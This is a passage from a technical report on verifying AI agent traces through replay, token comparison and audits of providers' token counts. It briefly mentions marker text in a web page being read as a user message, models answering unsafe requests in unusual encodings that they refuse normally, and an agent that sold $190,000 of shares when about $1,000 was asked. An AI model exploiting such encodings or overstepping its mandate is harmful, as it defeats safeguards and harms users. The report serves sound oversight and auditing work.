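
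RadixArk reports that the model server in its main test run could reuse stored computation for 96% of what it looked up. New messages and the choice of machine also affect reuse, so the remaining 4% is not the share of tokens that were wrong.

### When a token mismatch matters

Whether "having" is split into "h" plus "aving" or "hav" plus "ing" doesn't matter to someone reading a trace to find out what the model knew, because the model received the same word. A practical way to check a trace is to compare the tokens, decode only the places where they differ, and set aside those with identical text. The auditing program for T1 similarly compares text, because a token comparison would flag harmless re-encodings.

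Differences in text need more attention, although many are also harmless. A reader can usually ignore a missing newline or reordered fields in a tool call, but missing reasoning or a different tool call can change the reader's explanation of what the model did.

Special markers are an exception to the rule that token differences are harmless when the text is identical. In three of the responses that Dong and Qin examined, Llama-3.1-8B had spelled out one of its markers in ordinary tokens, and re-encoding turned that text into the actual marker, which the model treats as a signal about the structure of the conversation. The same conversion could happen if an agent opened a file or web page containing the text of a marker and the server didn't guard against it. The model might then read part of the page as a new message from the user. Someone investigating whether a tool result misled the model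 should look at the token IDs, because a marker and its spelled-out version look the same as text.

The text can also match even if a character is damaged. The length limit had cut off three other responses partway through a multi-byte character. A decoder replaces such a fragment with a standard symbol, so the text looks the same before and after re-encoding, but comparing the bytes reveals the difference.

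Unusual encodings can occasionally change a model's behaviour. Dong and Qin cite research showing that models mostly handle these encodings well, but do worse the further an encoding departs from the canonical one. They also cite a finding that a model can answer an unsafe request in an unusual encoding even though it refuses the same request in the normal one. A user who sends plain text can't choose its encoding, so this mainly concerns systems that accept token IDs from the caller. In those systems, a trace that records only the text could make it look as if the model had answered an unsafe request in its normal encoding.

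Token boundaries also matter when recomputing a model's probabilities from a trace, because the model assigns different probabilities to different encodings of the same text.

Differences between the re-encoded tokens and the generated ones matter most in training. Training software raises or lowers the probability of the tokens a model generated, so if it works from re-encoded text, it may adjust tokens the model never generated. Dong and Qin measured the effect by splitting tokens on purpose and computing a training update with and without the splits. With Qwen2.5-0.5B on addition, splitting about one token in 25 changed the update 0.556 times as much as using a completely different batch of responses did. This is a large effect, but that rate of splitting is 50 times the highest rate they found when they re-encoded responses without deliberate splits.

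The effect on the finished model is less clear. In each of 18 pairs of training runs on GSM8K, Dong and Qin trained one model on the original tokens and the other with a tenth of the tokens split. The model trained on the original tokens was more accurate in 14 pairs. Its average lead was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8, so the true difference could be zero.

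## Replaying a run and comparing it with the recording

In a replay, the checker runs part of the original system again and compares the new results with the trace. This can test the logged messages, which the checker assumes are correct when rebuilding a prompt from its template.

| Kind of replay | What runs again | What the checker copies from the trace | Likely causes of a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
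| Recorded-response replay | the harness | model responses and tool results | a changed harness or setting, or a false logged prompt |
| Action replay | the tools | tool calls and their arguments | a changed environment, or a false logged result |
| Live rerun | the harness, the model and the tools | the task and its settings | ordinary variation in the model or environment |

A replay can't test anything it copies from the trace. If a trace contains a false tool result, a recorded-response replay feeds that result to the harness, so the new prompt repeats it and matches the logged prompt. An action replay can reveal the error because it runs the tool again.

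### Running the harness with stored responses

In a recorded-response replay, the checker runs the same version of the harness that made the original run, but replaces the provider with a small server that returns the stored model responses in order and saves every request it receives. The replay also uses stored tool results instead of live ones.

In a replay of the invented run, the harness would again shorten the tool result before call 3, and the stand-in server would receive the short version. The server would also receive the unlogged message before call 4, as long as the harness adds it under the same conditions. Both requests would differ from the trace. The checker has to compare the trace with the requests the server received, because a second trace written by the harness would repeat the same logging errors and match the first.

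A replay can differ from the recording even when the trace is correct. The harness may put the current date in its system prompt, or someone may have edited an instruction file since the run. A second replay helps, because if the prompt differs between the two replays, it contains something that varies from one execution to the next.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records and replays runs. Developers mark model calls, tool calls and routing decisions as "boundaries", the points where a new execution could diverge. The tool saves the input and output each time the program crosses a boundary. In a full replay, every boundary returns its stored output, and only the code between boundaries runs. In a cut-point replay, the developer chooses some boundaries to run live, with new code if desired, while the others return their stored outputs.

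One of their examples is an agent that sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, when the user had asked for a trade of about $1,000. The cut-point replay returns the model's recorded request for the trade and then runs the trading tool live, so a developer can check whether a new version of the tool blocks the trade. A trace checker could instead run the original tool to test a logged tool result, which would make the replay an action replay.

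Chronicle matches each crossing to a stored output by the boundary's name and the crossing's position, so the third crossing of a boundary gets the third stored output. The replay stops if the program crosses that boundary more or fewer times than in the recording. This catches extra or missing calls, but not a change of order that leaves the counts the same. A changed prompt would also receive the old response, so a trace checker would need to compare each new input with the stored one. If nobody marked a call that can vary, it runs live without any warning.

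Chawla and Koul tested Chronicle on six recorded failures, each with a model call, a tool call and a second model call. In 20 repetitions, full replay reproduced every run exactly and made no model calls. The cut-point tests failed on all six faulty tools and passed on all six corrected ones. A comparison method that returned the stored output at every boundary failed both the faulty and corrected versions of each tool, because it never ran the tool's code.

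These results are evidence about Chronicle, not about the accuracy of traces. The "model" in all six incidents is a fixed simulation, so the exact reproduction was partly guaranteed by the setup, as Chawla and Koul acknowledge. They also wrote the incidents, corrections and tests together.

### NovaFabric's replay modes

The word "replay" can mean very different operations even within one product. NovaFabric is an open-source recorder that stores a run as a signed set of files. The September paper, *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), described four replay modes. An October report by the same author on version 0.107.0 lists five, and two of the original names now refer to something else.

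| Mode | September description | October description |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic | displays the record and runs nothing | the same |
| Mocked | runs the program with stored model responses but live tools | also returns stored results for some tools |
| Exact | runs the program with the same model, software and data | runs nothing; reports whether the recording has a fixed environment and a seed for every call |
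| Semantic | runs the program with a model that may differ, and compares meanings | runs nothing; scores recorded responses by text similarity |
| Intervention | – | runs the program with altered values to see what changes (experimental) |

An auditor who reads that a run "passed exact replay" therefore needs to know which version's description applies, because the phrase means that the program ran again in the September version, but only that the recording met the conditions for such a test in the October one.

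The modes also differ in what they guarantee. Forensic mode guarantees that replay makes no network or tool calls. In the September paper, mocked mode guarantees that the program will send the same model inputs in the same order, provided it reads nothing that the recording lacks. Exact mode guaranteed identical output only if the original run was deterministic, and semantic mode did not guarantee identical output.

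Mocked mode is the closest to a recorded-response replay, and its October rules suit a trace checker well. By default, the replay fails if the program makes a model call with no stored response, if a tool call has no match, or if a stored response remains unused at the end. If a model call were missing from the trace, the replay would fail when the program made that call. In the invented run, it would stop at the unlogged request for a session title, because the trace has no title to return. A call added to the trace would also make the replay fail, because its response would remain unused.

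A mocked replay may not finish if the recording lacks tool results. In the September evaluation, an agent decided whether to release software in ten scenarios. Mocked replay made no live model calls, but only two of the ten programs finished. Seyedkazemi Ardebili attributes this to the lack of stored tool results. The October version can return recorded results from tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents, and from some other tools. It can't return a result if the recorder kept only its hash. The October report contains no new experiments, so nobody has yet measured how many of the ten programs would now finish.

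NovaFabric's signature shows whether someone changed a record after the run, but it can't correct an error made during recording. A single model call may involve several network attempts. Versions before 0.105 counted these attempts as separate calls, and signed records from those versions still contain the doubled count.

### Why a live rerun takes a different path

A live rerun calls the model again, and a hosted model can answer the same prompt differently. At a temperature above zero, the server picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Even at temperature zero, small numerical differences can change which token is most likely.

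The differences begin with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

A machine that repeats the same additions in the same order gets the same answer, so rounding alone doesn't explain the variation. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) cites an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab that servers process requests from several users in a batch, and the batch size can change how the software splits up and adds the numbers. A user's result then depends on who else is using the server at the time. Setting a seed, the starting value for a random-number generator, makes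 the random choice of tokens repeatable but doesn't remove these numerical differences.

Users can see a model's token probabilities vary even when its text stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 returned varying probabilities when it was sent the single letter "x" repeatedly over two weeks. The paper also names hardware as a cause, since a provider is likely to send successive requests to different processors. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such variation is negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. The output is therefore most likely to change at tokens in that middle range.

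According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), providers may also install a new version of a model under the same name without announcing it. A rerun months later might then test a different model. Software exists that gives the same result regardless of the batch, but the provider has to install it.

In an agent, one changed token can lead to a different command, whose output then changes every later prompt. *AgentReplay* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much repeated runs differ. An open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, ran 50 times on each of two coding tasks, always choosing the most likely token. On the first task, the standard deviation of total input tokens was 26% of the mean. On the second, it was 142%, and 31 of the 50 runs got stuck in loops. If a rerun of a task like the second one uses half as many tokens as the trace records, that is very weak evidence that the trace is wrong.

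Pan and colleagues wanted to compare model servers under the same workload, so their tool forces each server to produce the recorded output tokens. On the second task, this reduced the variation in total running time from 115% of the mean to 1.3%. This kind of replay can't check the trace, because both the prompts and the responses come from the recording.

### Causal Agent Replay's match rate

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) deals with model variation by measuring it. The method looks for the step that caused a failure. It reconstructs the agent's context before a given step, has the model choose again, and lets the run continue from there. After many repetitions, it compares the failure rate with the original outcome.

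This only works if the reconstructed context is right, and when the model's choices vary, a single matching or different action can't show whether it is. Shah therefore reports an action-match rate (how often the model repeats the recorded action) and doesn't claim that the replay reproduces the run. Lowering the temperature wouldn't solve the problem, as Shah notes that some current models don't accept a temperature setting. A local model did replay exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed seed, because no other requests shared its batch.

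A trace checker could use the match rate to test a logged prompt. Suppose the unlogged 600-token message in the invented run told the agent to stop editing and write a summary. The recorded response to call 4 would then be a summary. If the checker sends the logged prompt, which lacks the message, the model will probably continue editing. Ten attempts without a summary would be evidence against the logged prompt, because if that prompt produced a summary half the time, the chance of seeing none in ten attempts would be about 0.1%.

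The result would still need to be compared with those from other steps. A low match rate throughout the run could mean that the provider has changed the model, while a low rate that begins at one call is better evidence that something is missing from that call's prompt. This use of the method is untested. Shah validated the method on simulated runs with known causes and gives no match rate for a hosted model.

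### Choosing what has to match

How well a rerun matches a trace depends on what the checker compares. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) introduces a framework, DFAH, that separates five levels: the final decision, the set of tools used, the tools in order, the tools with their arguments, and the tools with both arguments and results. Two runs that call the same tools in the same order also use the same set of tools, but they can still reach different decisions.

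In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 invented data problems three times each. It made the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In three cases from another task, GPT-OSS did the opposite, using the same sequence of tools every time but reaching different decisions.

Such percentages depend on the number of attempts. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, three attempts all agree 73% of the time, but eight attempts all agree only 43%. A checker who compares two models has to use the same number of attempts for both.

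In a follow-up study, *DFAH-Bench* (2026), Khatchadourian ran two newer models three times on each of 100 cases in July 2026. The table gives the average share of runs that matched the most common result for their case, after excluding cases with incomplete records.

| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tool names in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
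| Tool names, arguments and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

With three attempts, this measure can't fall below 33%, its value when all three differ, so the full paths agreed much less than a reader might assume from the figures of 45% and 51.5%. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order and reached the same decision in all three attempts. But in the first, it searched for earlier fixes with a slightly different term and found none, while in the other two it found a relevant entry. Someone comparing only tool names would have missed this difference.

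Two accurate traces of the same task can differ this much, so none of these differences points to an error in the traces. It also means that a live rerun is a weak test of a single trace.

Good agreement is weak evidence too, because the same harness can make the same logging error every time. In a separate test, Khatchadourian deleted either the first tool call or all tool calls from each record of 48 runs by two local models. The repeated runs agreed perfectly both before and after the deletion. Checking for the tools that each task required revealed half of the damaged records, while comparing them with a second record, made when each tool finished, revealed all of them. The second record came from the same program, so it would share some errors with the first.

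The data for the earlier study contain such errors. The harness logged a temperature of zero for requests to Anthropic that didn't specify a temperature. When decisions varied between attempts, it also rewrote the logs and left the lists of tool outputs empty. A rerun with this harness would have logged the same wrong temperature, and the two logs would have matched.

### Executing the recorded actions again

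An action replay takes its commands from the trace, so the model's variation doesn't affect it. But the results of most tools other than simulators also depend on files, installed software, outside services or the time.

To replay a run, the checker needs the environment as it was before the run, preferably from a copy saved independently of the trace. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) had no such copies. It collected 20,000 traces of people using coding agents and turned 129 of the requests into benchmark tasks. It rebuilt each user's files and software from evidence in the trace, then repeated the recorded tool calls. A model scored each result from 0 to 1 for agreement with the recorded one. Where the score was low, other agents changed the files or software, and the tool calls were repeated and scored again.

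The mean score of 0.9175 indicates that the rebuilt environments work well, which is what Shi and colleagues needed. The score can't show that the traces are accurate, because the method treats every disagreement as a defect in the environment. If a trace contained a false test result, an agent might edit the files until the tests gave that result.

Timestamps need special treatment in an action replay. *ControlScope* (2026) replays the beginning of a run in an isolated workspace and compares the calls, arguments, results and final files with the recording. It converts file timestamps to a standard form but preserves modification times that matter to the task. For example, a build program may use them to decide which files to recompile, so deleting all timestamps could change the result.

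Rerunning an action can also repeat its consequences. For example, replaying a recorded payment command would make a second payment. NovaFabric's mocked mode classifies the tools it runs live by their effects, from no effects to changes in outside systems. It requires the operator's permission for every class except the first, including read-only tools. A checker should use a test account or a simulated service wherever possible.

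### A replay of 71 failed AppWorld runs

In November, Liu and Lu (2026) published a detailed action replay in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*. They used AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes Python code to operate simulated apps, such as a phone, an email account and a music service. AppWorld then tests whether the agent completed its task.

The study covers all 71 failed runs in an archive of 147 runs made with a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. Liu and Lu started a fresh copy of AppWorld for each attempt and executed the archived code unchanged, without calling a model. They replayed each run twice with the declared settings, including a seed of 123 for Python's random-number generator. They replayed it twice more with the generator also reset to 123 before every interaction between the agent and AppWorld, making 284 attempts in all.

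A run counted as a match only if both attempts agreed with the archive on the printed output, the changes to AppWorld's 12 databases, and the verdict, including the numbers of passed and failed tests. Of the 71 runs, 42 matched under the declared settings and 68 matched with the generator reset each time.

Most of the difference of 26 runs comes from the text of login tokens, so it is a less serious failure to reproduce the originals than it appears. When an agent logs in, AppWorld returns a signed token with a randomly chosen expiry time. If the random number generator is at a different position than in the original run, the token has a different expiry time and its printed text changes. Liu and Lu's procedure stopped at the first difference in the output, and under the declared settings 25 replays stopped at such a token.

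Liu and Lu then executed the rest of the archived code for these 25 runs. In 24 of them, the database changes and the verdict matched the archive. The remaining run reached the time limit under both settings, even when they extended it to ten minutes, so its final state is unknown. Without the comparison of printed output, the difference between the two settings fell from 26 runs to 4.

| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset each time |
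|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 | 68 |
| The same, ignoring details of error messages | 42 | 70 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

Two runs matched only in the second row because of their error messages. One message had an extra line about the position in the code, and the other had a suggestion for a misspelled name. Such details often change between versions of Python, and Liu and Lu couldn't fully identify the software that made the original runs.

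The other four differences were real. In these runs, the printed output and the verdict matched under the declared settings, but the databases did not. Two lists of changes can differ in order and still produce the same data, so Liu and Lu compared the final contents of the tables. The phone app's tables, including those for users, text messages and password-reset codes, differed in both attempts. This is consistent with the app sending random reset codes by text message. When the random number generator was reset each time, the databases matched the archive.

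Repeated logins are closely linked to the mismatches. Of the 30 runs with at least two login requests, only 1 matched under the declared settings and 27 matched under the other setting. All 41 runs with at most one login matched under both. The runs with repeated logins also tended to be longer and use more apps, so logins may not be the only cause.

The comparison procedure can produce false alarms. AppWorld's test program can change which database the export function reads. If Liu and Lu had exported the databases after running the tests, matches would have fallen from 42 to 35 under the declared settings and from 68 to 58 under the other settings. They traced the problem to the export in all ten runs that would have stopped matching under the other settings, and exporting from the original databases removed every mismatch.

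The study supports the accuracy of the traces. Apart from details of error messages, 70 of the 71 traces matched once the random generator behaved suitably, and nothing indicates that the remaining one is wrong. Liu and Lu don't claim that the original harness reset its generator before every interaction, although the close match makes something similar plausible. The study covered only one agent and one old version of AppWorld, so other traces may not match as well.

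### Reading a difference

Someone who had stopped after the first AppWorld comparison might have rejected 29 traces, although 28 of them matched under the other setting, apart from details of error messages. Before a checker blames a trace, they should exclude randomness, clocks, credentials and changed services:

1. Repeat the replay without changing anything. If two replays differ from each other, something in the environment varies.
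2. Control the random generator. A single seed at the start may not be enough, so it is worth finding out when the original harness set the seed and how often.
3. Set the clock to the time of the original run, or convert times to a standard form while preserving those that affect the task.
4. Replace login tokens and other credentials with placeholders, using the same placeholder whenever the same token appears. The comparison can then still detect that the agent used two tokens instead of one.
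5. Compare the versions of the software and services. If an outside service may have changed, use a stored copy of its data or leave that call out.

Some differences will remain unexplained because nobody saved the old service or software. The checker should record these as unknown. Liu and Lu do this with the run that reached the time limit, counting it as neither a match nor a mismatch.

If a tool should be deterministic and every replay differs from the recording in the same way, a fault in the trace becomes more likely. Reading a file from a saved copy of the project is a good test, because neither time nor chance should affect the contents. The agent's later responses can also provide evidence. Suppose a logged test result ends before any error appears, but the replayed result contains an error in line 80 and the agent's next recorded response mentions line 80. The simplest explanation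 is that the model received the full result and the trace lost part of it.

Removing harmless differences from the comparison requires some care. In the AppWorld study, the changed tokens couldn't affect later actions because the replay followed the archived code, but a live agent would have read the changed text and might have acted on it.

### Reading a match

A match also proves only that the replay and the recording agree on what the checker can observe. Liu and Lu showed this with an AppWorld run of 65 interactions and 1,365 requests to the apps. Under both settings, the replay matched the archive on printed output, database changes and verdict. The contents of the database tables were identical too. The only difference they found at that point was the position of the random-number generator.

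Liu and Lu then added one more call to both replays, to have the music service send a password-reset code to the same address. Both calls succeeded and printed the same response, but the databases now differed. The difference disappeared when they set the two generators to the same position before the call. Either reset code would have worked, so the difference did no harm here, but it shows that two replays can pass every check and still diverge at the next step.

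The same run had a second hidden difference, with clearer consequences. It included 20 logins but printed only the first token. The archived run and the replay with repeated resets had used a single token, while the replay under the declared settings had used 20. Liu and Lu added a short program that logged out with the latest token and then used the first one for a read request and a write request. Under the declared settings, both requests succeeded and the playlist data gained one row. In the replay with repeated resets, the first and latest tokens were the same, so the service rejected both requests.

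The replay under the declared settings therefore matched the archive on every check, even though 19 of its 20 logins returned a different token. A checker would need the individual requests to find out which credentials the agent used. The different tokens don't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the agent completed its task.

Liu and Lu tried a second benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether models call functions correctly. They replayed 10 failed and 2 successful runs twice each and found no discrepancy in the 196 tool results, the visible state or the verdicts. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because they chose the 12 runs to cover different tools rather than at random, and 73 of the 98 calls in each round involved a simulated file system.

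That file system has hidden state of its own. In a separate test, Liu and Lu made two copies of it, one complete and one that kept the visible files but lost the current directory. Both copies passed the benchmark's check of visible state. But when the next command created a file, the incomplete copy put it in the wrong directory.

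## How far the provider's own token counts can be checked

Every comparison with token counts and bills relies on the provider having counted correctly. If the provider overstated its counts, a complete trace would appear to be missing text. Users can test some of the provider's figures, but others describe text or model calls that users never see.

### Which counts a user can recompute

Input counts are the easiest to check, because the user can recount the logged prompt. The user has to run the tokenizer on their own computer, since the provider's counting endpoint is not an independent check.

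If the harness in the invented run had made no errors but the provider had added 2% to every input count, the residual would be 54 tokens in call 1 and 166 in call 4. A checker might then suspect the harness of adding unlogged text. Sending test prompts directly to the provider would show that the provider was the cause, because the same 2% excess would appear without the harness.

The visible part of the output is almost as easy to check. A model can generate the same text as different token sequences, so a recount may not match the provider's count exactly, but in Dong and Qin's tests the differences affected fewer than one token in a thousand.

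Hidden reasoning is much harder to check because the user has no text to count. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the usage record of a call to OpenAI's o4-mini, which lists 2,950 output tokens. The user could recount the 326 answer tokens but not the 2,624 reasoning tokens, which made up 89% of the output. The share of reasoning tokens can be even larger. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 25 to 46 reasoning tokens per answer token for four OpenAI models, all now old.

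A hosted agent service may also hide its internal model calls. The user then can't see the prompts or the number of calls, and the bill may not list tokens. Manus, a service in Sun and colleagues' survey, charged $19 a month for 1,900 credits, enough for two or three complex tasks.

### Token inflation and call inflation

Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways in which hidden work can increase a bill. Token inflation increases the number of hidden tokens. Call inflation increases the number of model calls, tool calls or messages between the agents in a service. If the service uses the models and tools it promised, their formula for the overcharge reduces to

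overcharge = (*T*′ − *T*) · *a* + (*C*′ − *C*) · *b*

Here *T* and *C* are the tokens and calls the service actually used, *T*′ and *C*′ are the numbers it reported, and *a* and *b* are the prices per token and per call.

Both kinds of inflation can come from false reports or useless work. A provider might bill for a call that never happened, or split a simple task into ten calls when two would do. The formula covers only false reports, because unnecessary calls raise the actual and reported numbers equally. Useless work raises the customer's bill but leaves the usage record accurate, so it doesn't mislead someone who compares the record with a trace.

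### Three proposed audits

Researchers have proposed several audits of output counts. CoIn (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and PALACE (Wang and colleagues) cover hidden reasoning. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) proposes a statistical test of visible output.

| Audit | What the auditor examines | What the provider has to supply |
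|---|---|---|
| CoIn | samples from a record of the hidden reasoning, and the answer | a fingerprint of every reasoning token |
| PALACE | the prompt, the answer and the reported reasoning count | example prompts with their full reasoning and answers |
| Martingale test | the prompt, the visible output and its reported length | the model's next-token probabilities, unless the model is open |

All three address token inflation. They don't check how many calls an agent service made.

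### CoIn

CoIn requires the provider to commit to a record of the reasoning before anyone asks to see part of it:

1. The provider splits the hidden reasoning into blocks, for example of 256 tokens.
2. It computes an embedding of each token and each block, using a model chosen by the auditor. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The token's embedding and its block's embedding together form the token's fingerprint.
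3. It hashes each fingerprint, then combines and hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The provider sends the root to the auditor.
4. If a user requests an audit, the auditor asks for the fingerprints of randomly chosen tokens, along with the neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the root.

Checking one token in a tree of 4,096 tokens takes only 12 neighbouring hashes. If the recomputed root differs from the original, the fingerprint is not the one the provider committed to.

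A matching root doesn't show that the model generated the token, since the provider could have included meaningless text from the start. CoIn therefore also tests relevance. One small neural network scores how well the sampled tokens fit their block, and another scores how well the block fits the answer. A verifier combines the scores, either by averaging them or with a trained classifier. The audit begins with 30% of the blocks and adds more until the verifier accepts the response or no blocks remain. If the verifier never accepts the response, CoIn flags it, and the user can ask the provider to disclose the reasoning.

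Sun and colleagues tested CoIn on the open model DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about medicine, programming, mathematics and general questions, padding some samples with fabricated tokens. The trained verifier detected up to 94.7% of padded samples on average when there were three fabricated tokens for every genuine one, enough for a provider to charge for four times the actual reasoning. When only 10% of the tokens were fabricated, it detected 40.1%.

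The relevance scores also produce false alarms. On unpadded samples, the network that compares blocks with answers was right 87.9% of the time, and the one that compares tokens with blocks was right 82.9%. These figures are for single judgments, and the full audit can correct some errors by sampling more blocks. Genuine reasoning can look irrelevant because it contains failed attempts and digressions. Sun and colleagues gave a language model genuine blocks that the network had rejected, and the model also rejected 36.7% of them.

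CoIn relies on the provider to build the tree, answer the auditor's requests and reveal some of its reasoning. With 256-token blocks, auditing an honest response exposed the embeddings of 38% of its blocks on average.

### PALACE

PALACE estimates how many reasoning tokens a model should have needed for a given prompt and answer. The provider doesn't take part in the audits themselves, but it must first release prompts, reasoning traces and answers to train the estimator.

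The estimator is a small language model. Wang and colleagues first train it on general questions and then, by reinforcement learning, make separate versions for different subjects. If *y* is the true count and *ŷ* the estimate, the training reward is

*R* = max(0, 1 − |*ŷ* − *y*| / *y*)

An estimate of 1,500 tokens for a response that used 2,000 earns a reward of 0.75. During an audit, a classifier selects the version for the prompt's subject, and PALACE flags the response if the reported count is too far from the estimate.

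The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the four models that Wang and colleagues trained as estimators. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 33% of the true value. The paper gives no unit for the errors, but they only make sense as percentages.

| Subject | Correct estimates (%) | Average error per response (%) | Error in the total for all responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
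| General questions | 88.4 | 18.4 | 4.8 |
| Mathematics | 63.8 | 36.5 | 6.7 |
| Programming | 58.4 | 48.5 | 7.8 |
| Medicine | 59.7 | 33.6 | 16.7 |

Accuracy on general questions is high partly because the dataset is easy. About three-fifths of its reasoning traces contain between 500 and 1,100 tokens, and a simple network given only the lengths of the prompt and answer was correct 68% of the time.

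These errors are too large to judge a single response. In mathematics, the estimate was off by more than a third for 36% of responses with correct counts. The totals are more useful because high and low estimates partly cancel out. A provider that added 20% to every mathematics count would probably stand out over many responses if the user's questions resembled the training data. But the totals aren't always reliable, since the smallest estimator, LLaMA3.2-1B, had an error of 56% for medicine.

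### The martingale test

Artola Velasco and colleagues consider a provider that returns the correct text but overstates how many tokens the model used to write it. Their auditor sends a series of prompts and compares each reported token count with the average number of tokens the model would use for the same text.

The auditor estimates this average by having the model generate the text again several times, allowing only tokens that continue it correctly. This restriction distorts the probabilities, so the auditor weights each sample by how likely the unrestricted model was to produce it. The final formula makes the estimate unbiased, or right on average.

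Let *E*ᵢ be the reported length of output *i* minus the estimate. The auditor starts with a score of *M*₀ = 1 and updates it after every output:

*M*ᵢ = *M*ᵢ₋₁ · (1 + *λ* · *E*ᵢ)

The constant *λ* determines how strongly each output affects the score. If the provider is honest, *E*ᵢ averages zero, so the score is a martingale, meaning it has no tendency to rise or fall. The auditor accuses the provider if the score exceeds 1/*α*, where *α* is the acceptable risk of accusing an honest provider. For a risk of 5%, the threshold is 20. The risk stays at or below *α* however long the audit continues, as long as *λ* is small enough that the score can't become negative.

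For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the researchers used *λ* = 0.07. If the provider added one token to every output and the estimates were exact, the score would grow by 7% per output and exceed 20 at the 45th. With three added tokens per output, it would exceed 20 at the 16th. Real estimates vary, so detection can take longer.

The researchers simulated providers serving three small open models. They audited an honest provider 150 times for each model, with up to 100 outputs per audit, and the test never flagged it as dishonest. The test detected the dishonest providers after fewer than about 70 outputs.

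The test has a firmer statistical basis than the other two audits, but it needs next-token probabilities and the text. An auditor can't apply it to hidden reasoning unless the provider shares that text. For a closed model, the auditor would also need access to the model, perhaps through a legal requirement. Artola Velasco and colleagues cite an article of the EU AI Act that gives authorities access to the source code of high-risk systems in some circumstances.

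### The provider as the source of the evidence

*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) reports that inflated counts could satisfy all three audits. It argues more generally that evidence supplied by the audited party cannot settle an audit. The audits check whether text is relevant, whether a length is plausible or whether a series of reports is consistent. A false count can pass any of these checks because none of them observes the model generating tokens. The provider also supplies or influences the evidence and can often run the same test before submitting its report.

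The audits had high detection rates in the original experiments, but their designers also chose which kinds of inflation to test. A dishonest provider could choose its reports with the audit in mind, so those rates don't refute this argument. Hoque and colleagues accept that existing audits can discourage overcharging, and they do not claim that a reliable audit is impossible.

The argument has much less force for input counts, which the user can recompute except for any text that the provider adds.

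### Attested hardware, proofs and re-execution

Hoque and colleagues name three remedies that would tie a token count to the model's actual computation, but they didn't build any of them. Two need the provider's cooperation, and the third does too if the model is closed.

Attested hardware runs a program in a protected part of a processor, called a trusted execution environment, and produces a signed statement identifying the program. A small protected program could count the tokens in a visible answer and sign a receipt. For hidden reasoning, the model itself would have to run in the protected environment, because a program that only counts tokens can't establish where they came from.

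Estimates of how much this kind of protected execution reduces performance differ widely. Sun and colleagues say throughput falls by less than 3%, but give no source. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, cite a measurement of about 20% on NVIDIA's H100 processor. They add that only certain NVIDIA processors support such protected execution, so a company that uses other chips, such as Google's, would need a costly redesign.

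**Cryptographic proofs** let a provider show that it performed a computation correctly without revealing the model. Guo and colleagues think existing proofs of complete model runs are impractical for commercial services, partly because they require integer arithmetic, which is inefficient on current GPUs.

The IMMACULATE system reduces the computation needed by proving only a random sample of responses. The auditor sends queries that look like ordinary requests. For each query, the provider commits to the scores from which the model chose its tokens, then proves how far they are from the scores a full-precision version of the model would give for the same choices. Rounding causes small differences, while a substituted model or added tokens should cause larger ones.

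In Guo and colleagues' example, the provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test recognises only 1% of the dishonest responses. Each query then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the provider, and the number of queries needed for a 95% chance of detection is

*N* = log 0.05 / log(1 − 0.001) ≈ 3,000

This is a small number for a service that handles billions of requests a day, and the prototype reduced throughput by only about 1%. But the method assumes widespread cheating. If the provider cheated on 0.1% of requests, the auditor would need about 300,000 queries. If it cheated only one customer, an auditor posing as a different customer would never detect it.

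In **third-party re-execution**, someone independent runs the model again. This is possible now for an open model and takes about as much computation as the original run. A fresh run can't confirm the exact number of reasoning tokens, though, because the model may reason for longer or shorter than it did the first time. The third party would need the original tokens to check whether the model could plausibly have generated them. For a closed model, it would also need the model's weights.

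A bill can have correct token counts and still contain the wrong calls. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with TokenProv, a system for services in which a harness sends calls to providers through a broker. The companies on each side of a handoff sign a record of it, and the provider signs a receipt for each call. An auditor recalculates the bill and checks that every accepted call has exactly one receipt, which can reveal duplicate charges. The user can also sign a limit on the number of calls in advance, which lets TokenProv detect some forms of call inflation.

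The signed records add little delay. In tests with five open models, they added 54–66 milliseconds of processing before the user got the result of a request with eight model calls. With the smallest model, the whole request took about 19 seconds. But a signature shows only who reported a token count, not whether it is correct. Du and colleagues also tested cryptographic proofs, which took about 148 milliseconds per call but covered only the accounting, not the model's computation. When the harness, broker and provider colluded to produce consistent false records, the audit accepted them in all 500 trials.

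### Whether providers have deliberately overcounted

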